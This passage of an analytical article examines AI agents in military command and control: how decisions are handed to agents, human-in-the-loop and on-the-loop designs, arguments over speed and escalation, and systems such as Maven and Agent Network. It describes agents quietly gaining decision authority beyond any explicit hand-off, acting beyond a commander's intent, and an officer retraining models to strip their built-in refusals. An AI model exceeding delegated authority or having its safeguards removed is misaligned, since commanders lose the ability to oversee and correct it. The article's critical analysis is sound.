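# AI agents in military command and control: handing over decisions and sharing an understanding of the situation

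## What is agentic command and control, and what does it mean to hand over a decision?

In agentic command and control, AI agents do part of the sensing, planning, deciding or directing. Command and control (C2) is a designated commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. An AI agent is an AI model connected to memory, tools and a control loop so that it can pursue a goal over many steps.

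*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines five invented cases. In one, an agent tracks the status, readiness and availability of units across a theatre of operations. It queries reporting systems, logistics feeds and communications networks on its own initiative to stay current. When a unit finishes a task, takes losses or arrives from elsewhere, the agent works out which units could move where and proposes revised assignments to the commander without being asked. When more units come under the same command, the agent starts making recommendations about them too. The US Department of War plans something similar. Its Agent Network programme, announced in June 2026, is to use agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options.

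### Command, control and intent

The U.S. Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines command and control separately. Command is the authority that a commander lawfully holds over subordinates by rank or assignment. Control is the regulation of forces to accomplish the mission in line with the commander's intent. Richard and colleagues distinguish the two by function: to command is to set the intent and the starting conditions, and to control is to change those conditions as the situation develops. By either definition, the commander in the example commands when she decides where the main attack will fall. Moving a unit from one task to another to keep that attack going is control, which is the agent's role.

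Commander's intent is the commander's short statement of the purpose and desired end state of an operation. It lets subordinates act sensibly when the plan has broken down and no new order has reached them. Mission command extends this into a general way of running an army, in which the commander states the intent and leaves subordinates to choose how to carry it out. The U.S. Army traces the idea to Prussian reforms after a defeat by Napoleon, and to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857 and thought that no plan held with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. According to the Army's manual, no one person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle or could keep up with them all, and the leader on the spot often has the better view.

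So commanders delegate, but under the manual they first judge the subordinate's capabilities and experience, and they reserve some decisions for themselves. They can delegate authority but not responsibility, so they remain answerable for how their subordinates use that authority.

Under mission command, a commander states the intent and lets subordinates find the means. The Army's version depends on competence, mutual trust and a shared understanding between people who have trained together, which makes it hard to apply directly to software agents. A good test record might substitute for competence, but it is much less clear what would substitute for trust or shared understanding.

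A course of action is one of the alternative plans that a staff puts before a commander. Multi-domain operations combine effects on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. NATO's own definition, given in Allied Command Transformation's *Multi-Domain Operations and Digital Transformation* (2025), also covers synchronising military and non-military activities. These operations give a headquarters many more reports to read and many more unit movements to coordinate, which is a major reason for the interest in agents.

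### What makes software an agent

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), from Brazil's Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica, dates the shift from passive systems to agents to about 2022. Until then, systems built on large language models were mostly passive. They gave one answer to each user input, as a simple chatbot does, and could not plan or use other software. An agent works in a loop. It reasons about the goal, takes a step such as querying a database or a sensor, looks at the result and adjusts its plan, repeating this until it reaches the goal or needs a human.

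Older military decision aids also differ from agents in that each program does one job alone. Armed forces have long used such software to detect patterns in radar signals or classify objects in radar images. A classifier identifies a target, a second system estimates its position, and a human operator combines the outputs, forms a view of the situation and decides on a course of action. Braga and colleagues want agents to take over much of that combining. This seems to be the important change for C2, since combining reports into a view of the situation is a good part of a staff's job.

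Agency is a matter of degree, and Richard and colleagues break it down into seven properties. Applied to headquarters work, they are these:

- The agent keeps context from one session to the next and from one operator to the next (persistent memory). A system that testers examined in spring may therefore behave differently in summer, although nobody has changed the software.
- It adjusts its priorities to circumstances without an instruction to do so (objective flexibility), and its new goals may depart from the ones it received.
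- The set of platforms, databases and tools that it works with can grow after certification (expanding integration). In the readiness case, newly attached units could each bring further feeds.
- Its actions come out of reasoning towards a goal, so designers cannot list them all beforehand (open-ended action space). When a commander delegates a broad goal, the limits of what she has authorised are often unclear.
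- It chooses which sources to query and so shapes its own information (proactive information seeking).
- Each step feeds the next, so small variations build up along the way (accumulated non-determinism). Two staffs that put the same problem to the same planning system can receive different plans without either having made a mistake.
- An orchestrator, the agent that divides up a task, passes parts of it to subagents and combines what they return (multi-agent coordination and delegation). The agents typically communicate in ordinary language, with no fixed message format.

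The list comes from definitions in the research literature. Richard and colleagues did not measure these properties in fielded C2 systems, and they acknowledge that they mostly inferred how the properties complicate testing. The list is most useful as a guide to what to look for in a given system, which may have some of the properties strongly and others hardly at all.

Open-ended action is perhaps the easiest to underrate. Richard and colleagues imagine the readiness agent making two proposals. One would transfer a maintenance unit between support areas. The other would remove the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins, leaving the attacking force exposed when it is most vulnerable. The software treats both as reassignments of a unit, but a commander might leave the first to a junior officer and insist on hearing about the second. Unless someone has written that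 distinction into the system, the agent has the authority to do whatever its tools allow.

### The decision cycle and its limits

The best-known model of decision-making in war is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), developed by John Boyd, a US Air Force officer and strategist. A fighter pilot or a headquarters takes in information, interprets it using experience and context, chooses what to do, acts, and then observes the results. The orient step is especially important because it affects what people notice as well as what they do. Whoever completes the loop faster than the opponent gains an advantage.

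The loop's steps closely match those of an agent that senses, reasons and acts, and writers on military AI often use it. In *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (2024), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, expects AI to help most in observation and orientation, by giving people a rich understanding of the context before they decide or authorize an agent to act for them. Braga and colleagues propose judging a prototype partly by how much it shortens the time from observation to a set of options.

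The loop describes the steps a single decider goes through. As a model of command, it has a serious gap because it leaves out where that decider's authority ends, how higher and lower headquarters (the echelons) deal with one another, and how information travels between them. NATO's own C2 cycle, which divides the work into collecting, decision-making and effecting around a connecting function, shows more precisely where an agent might fit, but Richard and colleagues find that it has the same gap.

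In the readiness case, an agent at a senior headquarters observes that a battalion is idle, orients, and recommends moving it. But the battalion may be idle because its brigade commander is holding it back for something the senior headquarters doesn't know about. Each headquarters can run a quick and sensible loop while the two have conflicting plans for the same unit, and speeding up both loops would not resolve the conflict.

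### Who decides, who talks to whom, who knows what

Describing authority and echelons requires a different scheme. Alberts and Hayes (2006) present one in *Understanding Command and Control*, drawing on a three-year NATO research effort. They found the official definitions of C2 of little use for research, partly because those definitions concentrate on the legal distribution of authority. They consider first what functions an organisation performs, and only then who performs them. They classify approaches to C2 along three dimensions: the allocation of decision rights, the patterns of interaction among people and organisations, and the distribution of information.

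A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given kind of decision. According to Alberts and Hayes, this recognition can come from law, regulation, practice, role, merit or force of personality. The allocation of decision rights can range from one actor holding them all to every actor holding them equally, and real armed forces fall well between these extremes. An organisation rarely uses the same allocation throughout, since its intelligence branch may work quite differently from its logistics branch, and crisis management may work differently from open war.

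The dimensions affect one another. Alberts and Hayes treat decision rights as the most fundamental, because they affect who communicates with whom, and the two together largely determine who knows what. The other dimensions can also affect decision rights. When a small unit walks into an ambush, its leader reacts without waiting for a new plan, then tells headquarters and asks for support. If his action goes beyond the existing guidance, he has changed the distribution of decisions on the spot. Alberts and Hayes therefore want to know where an organisation actually operates on these dimensions, since tradition, culture or the level of training can make the real allocation of decision rights differ from the formal one.

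Agents can widen that difference. Richard and colleagues argue that introducing agents shifts all three dimensions at once, often without the organisation explicitly deciding on it, and they use cases to show how this could happen.

A system that coordinates several command levels gains decision rights when it reorders priorities as a campaign develops. Control means changing conditions in response to events, so the software now exercises part of it, although no order assigned it that role. A commander cannot tell from the new priorities alone whether they follow from fresh intelligence or from a misreading of her intent. Decision rights can also pass to a system that only recommends. If officers come to approve nearly everything the readiness agent proposes, the agent is in effect making the decisions.

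In another of the cases, an orchestrator does the coordination that officers from different branches used to do by talking to each other. One subagent works out supply, a second strike options and a third intelligence collection, and the orchestrator merges the results into courses of action. The officers also caught mistakes by talking. For example, a supply plan and a strike plan can each be sound but assume different timelines. Without those conversations, nobody may notice the mismatch until late.

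An agent's memory affects who knows what. At sea, an agent might maintain the common operating picture, the display of forces and events that several headquarters share, through successive changes of watch. The relieving officer inherits everything in it, including conclusions the agent drew from earlier sightings. If the display does not mark which entries are observations and which are inferences, the officer has more information than before but is less able to judge how far to rely on it.

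An agent that selects its own sources affects what a commander sees. This part of the argument follows from the design and needs little further evidence. The prediction that approval will become routine concerns human behaviour, and an invented case cannot establish it. The term "decision rights" fits agents imperfectly, because Alberts and Hayes assign these rights to individuals and organisations, and software is neither. But they list "practice" among the ways an authority gains acceptance, so a staff that habitually acts on an agent's output has in effect given it authority that no regulation granted.

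### Handing over a decision

In a decision hand-off, a human gives an agent the right to make a decision under stated conditions. In the readiness case, a commander might let the agent move maintenance units within the rear area for the next twelve hours, so long as no combat unit loses its support. In a hand-back, the agent returns the decision to a human, either because the agent requests it or because a human intervenes. The agent would have to hand back the decision if, for example, the only available maintenance unit were already supporting a combat unit. A hand-off transfers only authority, and under the U.S. Army's rule on delegation the commander stays responsible for the result.

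Two phrases describe the human's position while the agent works. With a human in the loop, the system waits for human approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a human stops it. The practical difference shows when the responsible officer is busy, asleep or cut off: in the loop, nothing happens, and on the loop, the action goes ahead. (Writers on automation distinguish finer levels than these two.)

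Braga and colleagues propose a human-in-the-loop design in which any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems must pass an approval gate. At the operational level, the agent may correlate information and propose courses of action, always subject to the commander's approval. At the tactical level, it may only issue alerts and suggestions, and it never carries out an attack by itself. Formally, humans hand over no operational decisions to the agent.

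However, the gate comes at the end of the process. By then, the orchestrator has divided the problem into parts, the agents have chosen which permitted sources to consult, and something has determined which options to show and in what order. Suppose six units could take over a task. The readiness agent drops two because the reports on them are out of date, ranks the other four, and displays the top three. The commander makes a real choice among those three, but the other three units were gone before she looked. Alberts and Hayes define a decision as a choice among alternatives, even if the decision-maker is unaware of having made it. By that definition, dropping the two units was a decision, and so was leaving out the fourth-ranked one.

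Braga and colleagues require each recommendation to come with a justification that a reader can trace to the sources consulted, and they want commanders to set the ranking criteria in advance. Both measures would help, but a list of the sources an agent used does not show which ones it passed over, so the designers would also have to make the agent record those.

Human staffs have always done much the same. An operations officer reads some reports and skims others, then brings the commander three of the dozen courses of action the staff considered, and nobody calls it a transfer of command. It would be unreasonable to demand that an agent have no influence on the decisions it supports. But the commander gave the officer a defined job after forming a view of his judgement, and she can ask him what he left out and why. An agent may acquire the same influence simply because a technician connected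 it to one more database. In that case, a decision right has moved without a hand-off, because nobody stated the conditions or arranged how the decision would return to the commander.

It also matters a great deal whether the commander and the agent interpret the situation the same way, because she can hardly correct the agent's selection without seeing the premises behind it. The term "cognitive convergence" describes humans and agents increasingly agreeing on how to interpret a situation and what to expect next. It has no settled definition, and humans and agents can agree on an interpretation that is wrong.

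## Why would a commander hand decisions to AI agents, and what speaks against it?

Advocates of agentic C2 give four main reasons for it: staffs receive more data than they can read, an opponent who decides faster gains the initiative, large headquarters are slow and easy to target, and units that lose contact with their superiors still have to act. Agents that only prepared decisions for humans would do much to solve the problems of data and headquarters size. Speed and lost communications are reasons to let agents make the decisions themselves, and the objections to that are more serious.

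### More data than a staff can read

Scale AI, which supplies such systems to the US Department of War, uses data volume as a selling point in *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026). The company argues that agents should search and interpret incoming data first, because sensors now deliver more than people can absorb and agents can look for anomalies at machine speed. It is developing an alerting system that flags anomalies and redirects sensors towards them. Its planning system uses simulations to produce courses of action, a job that the company says now takes months. Humans would still set the intent, apply judgement and own the risk.

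The premises are plausible, but they only establish a need for filtering. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, published by the US Army War College, describes a scene in which an AI system infers from heat signatures and supply patterns that a ravine may hold an artillery staging point. A leader named Shevchenko requests a strike without waiting for the full feeds, while analysts at headquarters are still working through the rest. The software handles the volume of data, but a human makes the decision. An advocate of delegation would also have to show that the human would decide badly or too late even with a good summary, which the quantity of data doesn't establish.

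Filtering also changes how the staff spends its time. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, expects commanders and staffs to spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it and judging how uncertain it is. If he is right, a staff that once spent a morning reading supply reports might get a summary in a minute but still need much of the morning to judge whether it is reliable. According to the National Defense University's *Losing the Loop*, early AI systems for intelligence and surveillance have already shown that when a machine selects the options, it can narrow what people think possible before they begin their review.

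### Deciding faster than the opponent

The most enthusiastic advocates of handing decisions to AI agents cite speed. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025), Jensen and Kwon describe seeing the battlefield and acting on it faster than the opponent as the new theory of victory. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (2025), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Jensen and Strohmeyer want smaller staffs so that US commanders can outpace China's.

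Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, goes furthest, in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026). He has in mind a war between forces that both have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI able to do every cognitive task at least as well as humans. His argument runs as follows:

1. In such a war, events will move faster than any human can follow.
2. A side that waits for a human to approve or stop an action will be slower than a side that doesn't.
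3. The slower side will lose the decisive early battles.
4. So any force that keeps humans in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose.

The third premise is the doubtful one, because a faster decision helps only where deciding is the bottleneck. As an invented example, suppose a counter-attack takes ten hours from the first report to the moment the troops move, and the commander's decision takes thirty minutes of that. An agent that decided instantly would shorten the total by 5%, because the other nine and a half hours are spent arranging fuel, ammunition and roads. Jensen and Strohmeyer themselves quote an observation that a division's main command post, once it speeds up, can often outpace the sustainment and protection staffs that support it from other sites.

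Lacey concedes a similar point, since he expects the two sides to run out of drones and missiles before either wins. Soldiers would then have to take and hold the ground, and the pace of the war would depend on factories and transport. He also accepts that AGI systems may prove brittle and collapse in situations outside their training data. His argument is much stronger for decisions that take effect within seconds, such as intercepting a missile or isolating a computer network under attack.

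### Weighing delay against error

An invented example shows how to weigh speed against accuracy. At a logistics headquarters, an agent can reroute supply convoys when a road closes. It decides five minutes sooner than the duty officer, but it chooses wrongly in 4% of cases and the officer in 1%. A wrong choice costs 100 units, in whatever measure of harm the headquarters uses. For each of them, the expected cost of a decision is the chance of an error times the cost of an error, plus the minutes taken times the cost per minute. Comparing the two gives a rule. Delegate when

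(agent error rate − human error rate) × cost of an error < minutes saved × cost per minute.

The left side is (0.04 − 0.01) × 100, or 3. If delay does 0.4 units of harm a minute, the five minutes add up to 2, and the officer should decide. At 1 unit a minute they add up to 5, and the agent should decide. The break-even point is 0.6 a minute. If a wrong turn could lead the convoy into an ambush and do 200 units of harm, the left side doubles to 6, and the officer should keep the decision even when delay does 1 unit of harm a minute. An agent that made fewer errors than the officer would be the better choice even without urgency.

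"Minutes saved" should mean how much sooner the convoy gets moving. If the drivers need another twenty minutes to load, the agent's quick answer saves no time, but its extra errors remain.

The formula treats the error rates as fixed, but they rarely are. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, cites test results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. In all six attempts, it solved a robotics task that would take a human expert 30 hours, but it failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Human officers are uneven too, but a commander has a fair idea of what a tired captain is likely to get wrong. An agent's 4% error rate on road closures is weak evidence of how it will do when a bridge is intact but too weak for the trucks.

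An adversary can also induce errors, which an error rate measured in a peacetime exercise doesn't include. Jensen and Strohmeyer expect Chinese forces to jam links, inject false intelligence and corrupt the data that agents use. An opponent who learns what misleads an agent can use it when it would do the most damage. Errors may also happen together. Nichols points out that agents running copies of the same model can all fail in the same way, whereas one soldier's bad day doesn't affect a thousand others. An average error rate of 4% could mean that a few convoys are misrouted each week, or that every convoy in the theatre takes the same wrong road once a month.

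Finally, the formula omits duties that a commander may not trade for time. With a high enough cost per minute, it would justify skipping the check on whether a target is a civilian building. In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) add that a commander who knows which data an algorithm weighted most heavily still does not know whether the action was right, or why anyone should take it. Even Lacey, who thinks that every nanosecond will matter at the start of an AGI war, reserves the decision to start one for humans.

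### Two fast systems facing each other

Lacey's exception is hard to maintain. He makes it because false alerts have brought the world close to nuclear war before, but he would also let military systems defend themselves without human authorisation once an enemy has initiated combat. If no human has time to determine whether the enemy has done so, the software will have to, and if it acts on a false alarm, it will launch the first attack of the war.

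Annett and Giordano, who work on disruptive technology at the National Defense University, argue that human commanders are valuable partly because they can adjust the pace. Systems built for speed can fall into cycles of action and reaction that escalate beyond human comprehension or control, particularly when the opponent also has autonomous systems. For example, one side's agents might detect ships moving and put missiles on alert, which the other side's agents then treat as preparation for an attack. This can happen without either system malfunctioning. The essay doesn't estimate how likely such escalation is, but the mechanism doesn't depend on exotic assumptions about AI.

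This also affects how to read the formula, because the harm done by a minute's delay depends partly on how fast the opponent is. If both sides delegate to keep up with each other, each makes waiting more harmful for the other, and both can end up accepting more errors without either gaining an advantage. Annett similarly observes in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence* that competition rewards those who can decide at computer speed, but that faster tools reduce neither the risk of escalation nor human accountability.

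*Losing the Loop* argues that friction used to restrain military organisations by forcing people to pause and reflect, and that AI removes much of it. Jensen and Strohmeyer are interested in speed but also see value in hesitation. They cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders, and conclude that human judgement is an irreplaceable safeguard in the first, ambiguous phase of a blockade. The argument for speed therefore seems weakest before fighting starts, when an unnecessary action does the most harm and a few hours of delay may do very little.

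### Headquarters that are slow and easy to target

Jensen argues against large headquarters in *AI is about to reshape command structures* (Defense One, 2025). He says military staffs still have the form they had under Napoleon but have grown to cope with air, space and information operations, and that each addition requires more coordination and brings less benefit. The resulting command posts are large and full of transmitters, so an enemy can locate and strike them with missiles, artillery and drones. Jensen cites the "Graveyard of Command Posts" in Ukraine, where Russian headquarters that stayed in one place became targets. He concludes that armed forces can have smaller, more effective staffs because agents can do routine staff work.

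That conclusion concerns who does the work. Jensen keeps a human in the loop, and a commander could cut her staff from five hundred to fifty without giving agents the authority to make any decisions. In practice, it may be hard to keep the work separate from the decisions, since fifty people can't check what five hundred used to produce.

Jensen and Strohmeyer describe three ways of organising such a staff, each taken from a sociologist's theory. We can compare them by considering a division preparing to defend against an attack.

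The **Networked Staff**, inspired by Bruno Latour, keeps the familiar staff sections but makes them smaller and gives each its own agent. A few intelligence officers work with their agent to assess what the enemy might do. Their assessment goes directly to the agent for fires (artillery and missiles), which identifies possible target areas and checks them against the ammunition in stock. Human experts review the agents' conclusions before they reach the commander. The design works less well when links between agents break, and the reviews slow it down. The sections may also develop conflicting priorities.

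The **Relational Staff**, based on Harrison White's ideas, has the fewest people. Agents form clusters, which the report calls netdoms, and each cluster does the work of an entire planning staff in seconds. The commander might ask one cluster for a defence that wears the enemy down as he advances and another for a strike that disrupts his attack before it begins. She then compares the finished plans, a role called the "switcher". The design depends on her, because more plans won't help if she lacks the experience to ask good questions. Switchers would also be scarce and valuable, and Jensen and Strohmeyer expect an enemy to target them with blackmail and assassination as well as jamming.

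The **Adaptive Staff**, which draws on Andrew Abbott's work, relies on feedback. In one example, a small staff and a planning agent work out a defence along a river and a ridge. Operations agents test the plan against the readiness of units, supplies and the enemy's likely approaches, and their results go back into planning. This continues during the battle, so no plan is ever final. But agents may cause delays while they wait for new data, competing recommendations may overwhelm the staff, and a commander may struggle to trace where a recommendation came from. When the plan keeps changing, it can also be unclear what exactly she approved.

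To compare the designs, the researchers gave three language models (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) a library of over 200 texts and had them score each design against three campaigns from Chinese doctrine. Higher scores are better.

| Design | Blockade | Firepower strike | Landing | Published overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |
| Relational | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
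| Adaptive | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.39 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer favour the Adaptive Staff based on these scores and on three workshops, in each of which about ten officers discussed the models' answers. They rightly call the results "only illustrative", because no staff of any of the three kinds planned anything. The differences are statistically significant, but this shows only that the language models' answers were fairly consistent. The scoring also left out the conventional staff, so it can't show that any of the designs improves on what armies have now.

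The report also gives the Adaptive Staff's mean score as 4.39, but its three campaign scores average 4.23. The means in the other two rows are correct. A landing score of 4.70 would produce the published mean and put the Adaptive Staff ahead of the Relational Staff in the one campaign it apparently lost. According to Jensen's Defense One article, the Adaptive Staff won in every case, so it is uncertain which of the two scored higher in the landing campaign.

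The study isn't independent of the people who build such systems. The Pentagon's AI office funded it, Strohmeyer is Scale AI's director of agentic warfare, and the team used that company's Donovan platform. The designs are still useful as proposals for experiments, which are the report's main recommendation.

A contributor to Military Strategy Magazine points out that the whole case for replacing the Napoleonic staff depends on large language models being suited to military planning. Jensen and Strohmeyer worry that officers learn a great deal from making plans, even ones they later discard, and that agents could take that away. A smaller headquarters also needs computing power, and Nichols observes that if it comes from a distant data centre, the enemy has a new and very large target.

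### Deciding without a link to headquarters

Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, argues that an enemy will cut the links between commanders and their forces, that decisions will still arise, and that mission command expects subordinates to carry out the commander's intent in exactly this situation. On this argument, agents too must be able to act without contact if they are to be useful in a contested fight. Scale AI agrees, writing that systems may have to operate with full autonomy for extended periods where an enemy jams communications. But the company's shorter paper, *Agentic Warfare*, says that AI is unreliable without humans and that their exact role "remains to be fully defined", which a buyer would want settled before communications fail.

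This is the strongest of the four arguments for handing over decisions, at least for an unmanned ship or software where no human is present. But many units that lose contact still have people in them. For these, Defense.info's *Who Really Commands?* (2026) describes Murielle Delaporte's alternative, in which a section leader can question a database in ordinary language and so has a better chance of acting within the intent of a commander she can't reach. The agent supplies the knowledge, and the section leader, who knows the unit, still makes the decision.

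An agent may also lose contact with its own model. Nichols criticizes what he calls remote cognition, where the model runs on a vendor's servers. An enemy can cut that link too, and a contract dispute or a change of policy could disable the model before any fighting starts. He wants units to run smaller models on hardware they control, and to send forward only a model whose loss they can accept. This seems sensible, but it has drawbacks that he mentions only in part. Small models that run without graphics cards are slow. He also retrains his models and strips out refusals that the makers built in, which he admits is imprecise and calls for fresh testing. The agent that decides alone may therefore differ from the one that performed well at headquarters.

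Annett and Giordano object to letting agents act alone because an AI system may do something that nobody programmed or anticipated, and so go beyond what its commander intended. They call this "insubordination by algorithm". Nobody can correct the system if its communications link is down.

The phrase is slightly misleading, since insubordination normally means that someone understood an order and refused it. It also covers too much, because mission command depends on subordinates doing things that nobody anticipated. An agent that sends a convoy down a road missing from the plan may be serving the commander's intent very well. Annett and Giordano have reason to fear unplanned action only when it defeats the purpose of the operation, for instance if the new road reveals the position of a hidden reserve. The agent can avoid that only if the intent it received mentioned the reserve, or if it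 can infer that the reserve matters.

### Can software be a subordinate?

Nichols thinks the main problem is the word "use", which treats agents as tools. He wants the Department of Defense to treat them as subordinates instead, by placing them in units under human commanders, qualifying them on real missions and holding the commanders responsible for the risk. Since 2023 he has run dozens of agents on computers in his basement, where they look for underpriced AI hardware and try to buy it before resellers do. He acknowledges that nobody audits him and that he loses only his own money when his agents fail. His hobby suggests that agents can pursue a stated purpose where mistakes do little harm, but it is not evidence of much more.

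Annett and Giordano started from the opposite position, and in 2025 called it fundamentally inappropriate for autonomous agents to be the primary drivers of military C2. They wanted AI to strengthen human judgement and people to remain responsible for anything consequential. In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), they reject the obvious way to do this, requiring human approval, because it comes too late. The software has by then already narrowed the choice, as with Braga and colleagues' approval gate. Approving every earlier step would lose the speed that made AI attractive.

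Annett and Giordano's solution is to build the commander's intent into the software. They describe an agent's behaviour as a spectrum, A(*f*), where *f* is how often something changes. Intent, policy limits and long-term objectives change slowly and sit at the low end, while reactions to local events sit at the high end. A weighting function, W(*f*), preserves the slow components and damps or amplifies the fast ones according to the mission and the acceptable risk. Applying W to A gives the system's actual behaviour. The idea is attractive because commanders want subordinates who hold to the purpose but adapt the details. So far it is closer to a metaphor than a method, because Annett and Giordano don't explain how to measure A for a real agent or how to turn a sentence such as "keep the crossing open until the brigade is over" into a W.

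In practice, both sides want a commander to set limits beforehand within which software can act without further approval, but they view the software differently. Nichols sees it as a subordinate that has to earn trust through its record. Annett and Giordano see it as a system whose design carries human authority, so the commander's responsibility extends to how engineers configured it.

Whether mission command carries over to AI agents depends on which part of it is meant. Jensen and Kwon list seven principles in the Army's version: intent, competence, trust and shared understanding, plus mission-type orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. They believe a soldier could state an intent to a machine, including its purpose and limitations, if the two shared a set of reference points, which they want the Army to collect from exercises and war games. Lacey expects the intent for an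 AGI force to run to tens of thousands of pages. Earlier plans could leave moral limits unstated because human commanders would supply them, but a machine needs them in writing. An intent that long is really a war plan, as he partly acknowledges, and mission command is meant for situations where the plan has stopped working.

Nichols summarises mission command as "centralized planning, decentralized execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* calls this formula rather empty, since execution is decentralised even in the Russian understanding of command. On a stricter reading of mission command, the commander sets only the intent and subordinates do their own planning. AI agents that only execute a central plan would be doing something less demanding than that, and probably safer.

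The largest gap is answerability. A person given authority has to answer for how he uses it, and if he fails, his superiors can retrain, relieve or punish him. Nichols recognises that agents aren't held answerable in this way. An agent can pass tasks to subagents, but nobody below the commander becomes answerable for those tasks. A commander can withdraw an agent that fails, but it has no career to lose. Nichols argues that the commander who fielded the agent is fully answerable for it.

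This settles, at least as a matter of military principle, who answers for a decision afterwards, but answerability also restrains people before they act. A lieutenant who will have to explain himself to his colonel tends to ask about an order that looks wrong, and to think twice before interpreting it loosely. An agent has no such stake in the outcome, so its restraint has to come from its training, its tool permissions and the conditions of the hand-off. Taking responsibility for a risk also means little unless the commander can estimate it. Nichols expects agents to issue tasks that no human wrote, and fewer humans to share the burden. A commander could then be answerable for thousands of choices she never saw.

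It seems reasonable to give an agent a purpose, some limits and a free choice of means when it has a good record on that kind of task and failure would be tolerable. A commander gives a trusted officer wider latitude because of things that an agent lacks, and matching the officer's test score does not justify giving an agent the same latitude. Nichols's practical proposal is similarly cautious. Half a dozen officers would each spend a year commanding an agentic unit with ten humans, including a lawyer and an officer who certifies the technology. The units would record model versions, orders, agent taskings and human interventions. They would begin with intelligence and cyber operations, move on to other non-kinetic work, and stop short of using physical force.

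## What have armed forces fielded, and what have their trials shown?

Nichols's agentic units remain a proposal. US headquarters already use a good deal of AI, mostly to gather information and draw up options for people. The Department of War has announced networks of agents that would do more of this work, and the Air Force and the Army have tested parts of such systems in exercises. These trials are good evidence that software produces options much faster than a staff does, but weaker evidence that the options are sound. They provide almost no evidence about what happens when a commander lets an agent decide.

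### Systems in use

The Maven Smart System is the department's flagship AI system in wartime use. Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, described it to a House subcommittee in May in *Written Statement for the Record*. The system grew out of Project Maven, which started in 2017, when intelligence analysts could spend sixteen hours a day watching drone video for signs of a threat. Engineers trained software to flag objects of interest so that the analysts knew where to look. The system now brings intelligence from many sources into one display with common workflows, and more than 50,000 people use it.

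According to Stanley, Maven and a related data platform enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. He says in one place that targeting timelines fell from days to seconds, and in another that the time needed to synchronise targeting fell from weeks to hours. These may refer to different steps, but he doesn't define either. He also gives no error rate, so readers can't tell how many of the targets struck the software had misidentified, or how often officers rejected its suggestions. Stanley concludes that the question is now how to scale such systems rather than whether they work, but his figures are mainly evidence of heavy use.

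Nothing in his account suggests that commanders let Maven make decisions. Maven matters for agentic C2 because it holds the data and display that agents would use. US European Command has already adapted Maven to replace its old common operating picture, and is now developing an agentic initiative with Stanley's office.

The department also has very many agents in daily use, though few seem to have much to do with command. Stanley counts over 60,000 on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, which had 1.2 million users by May 2026. The growth is recent. In September 2025, The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* cited a senior Pentagon official who said that less than 2% of a workforce of three million used any AI in their jobs. Staff can now build agents without writing code, and the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*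 gives after-action reports, memos and financial data analysis as example uses. Some agents are closer to operations. Stanley mentions some that give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. Army Cyber Command runs agents on its networks, though its commander says in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) that all their work still has a human in the loop.

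Early in Epic Fury, Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which also bore out one of Nichols's worries. The department's plans therefore include portable data centres of up to one megawatt, which could run models close to the fighting without an outside connection. Stanley presents these as part of a construction programme, so for now they count only as announcements.

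### Agent Network

The Department of War announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026. Stanley's office leads it with US Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command. The department has since renamed the office, as Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported in November. The main contractors are Palantir, whose software underlies Maven, and Lumbra, which supplies technology for coordinating agents.

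According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan defence intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. MeriTalk adds that they will recommend courses of action and speed up work that people now coordinate by hand across systems and teams. The first uses will be in military decision-making and "predictive targeting". The department describes a wider range of uses on its AI website, from planning a campaign to executing a kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

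Officially, every decision stays with a commander, and Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That rules out an agent launching an attack on its own authority, but MeriTalk reports that humans will have "supervisory roles", which could put them either in the loop or on the loop. "Select" is also ambiguous, since an agent that shows a commander four possible targets has already excluded others, much as the readiness agent did with its shortlist of units.

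Agent Network is best regarded as a programme in development, although the department calls it a launch. The department promises testing and operational evaluation throughout development and fielding, and it published no results with the announcement.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports several doubts. One, from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, concerns what language models can compute. A model performs a limited number of operations for each token, the small piece of text that it reads or writes. If a problem needs more computation than that allows, the model will give an answer without fully working it out. This is a fair warning about asking a language model to solve a hard scheduling problem without other software. It applies less to agents, which can pass the problem to ordinary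 scheduling software, provided they recognise that they should.

The other doubt seems more pressing. A defence intelligence security official who doesn't work on Agent Network told Defense One that many offices are enthusiastically building agents and that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. A single platform already has 60,000 agents, which helps explain the difficulty.

### Thunderforge and Next Generation Command and Control

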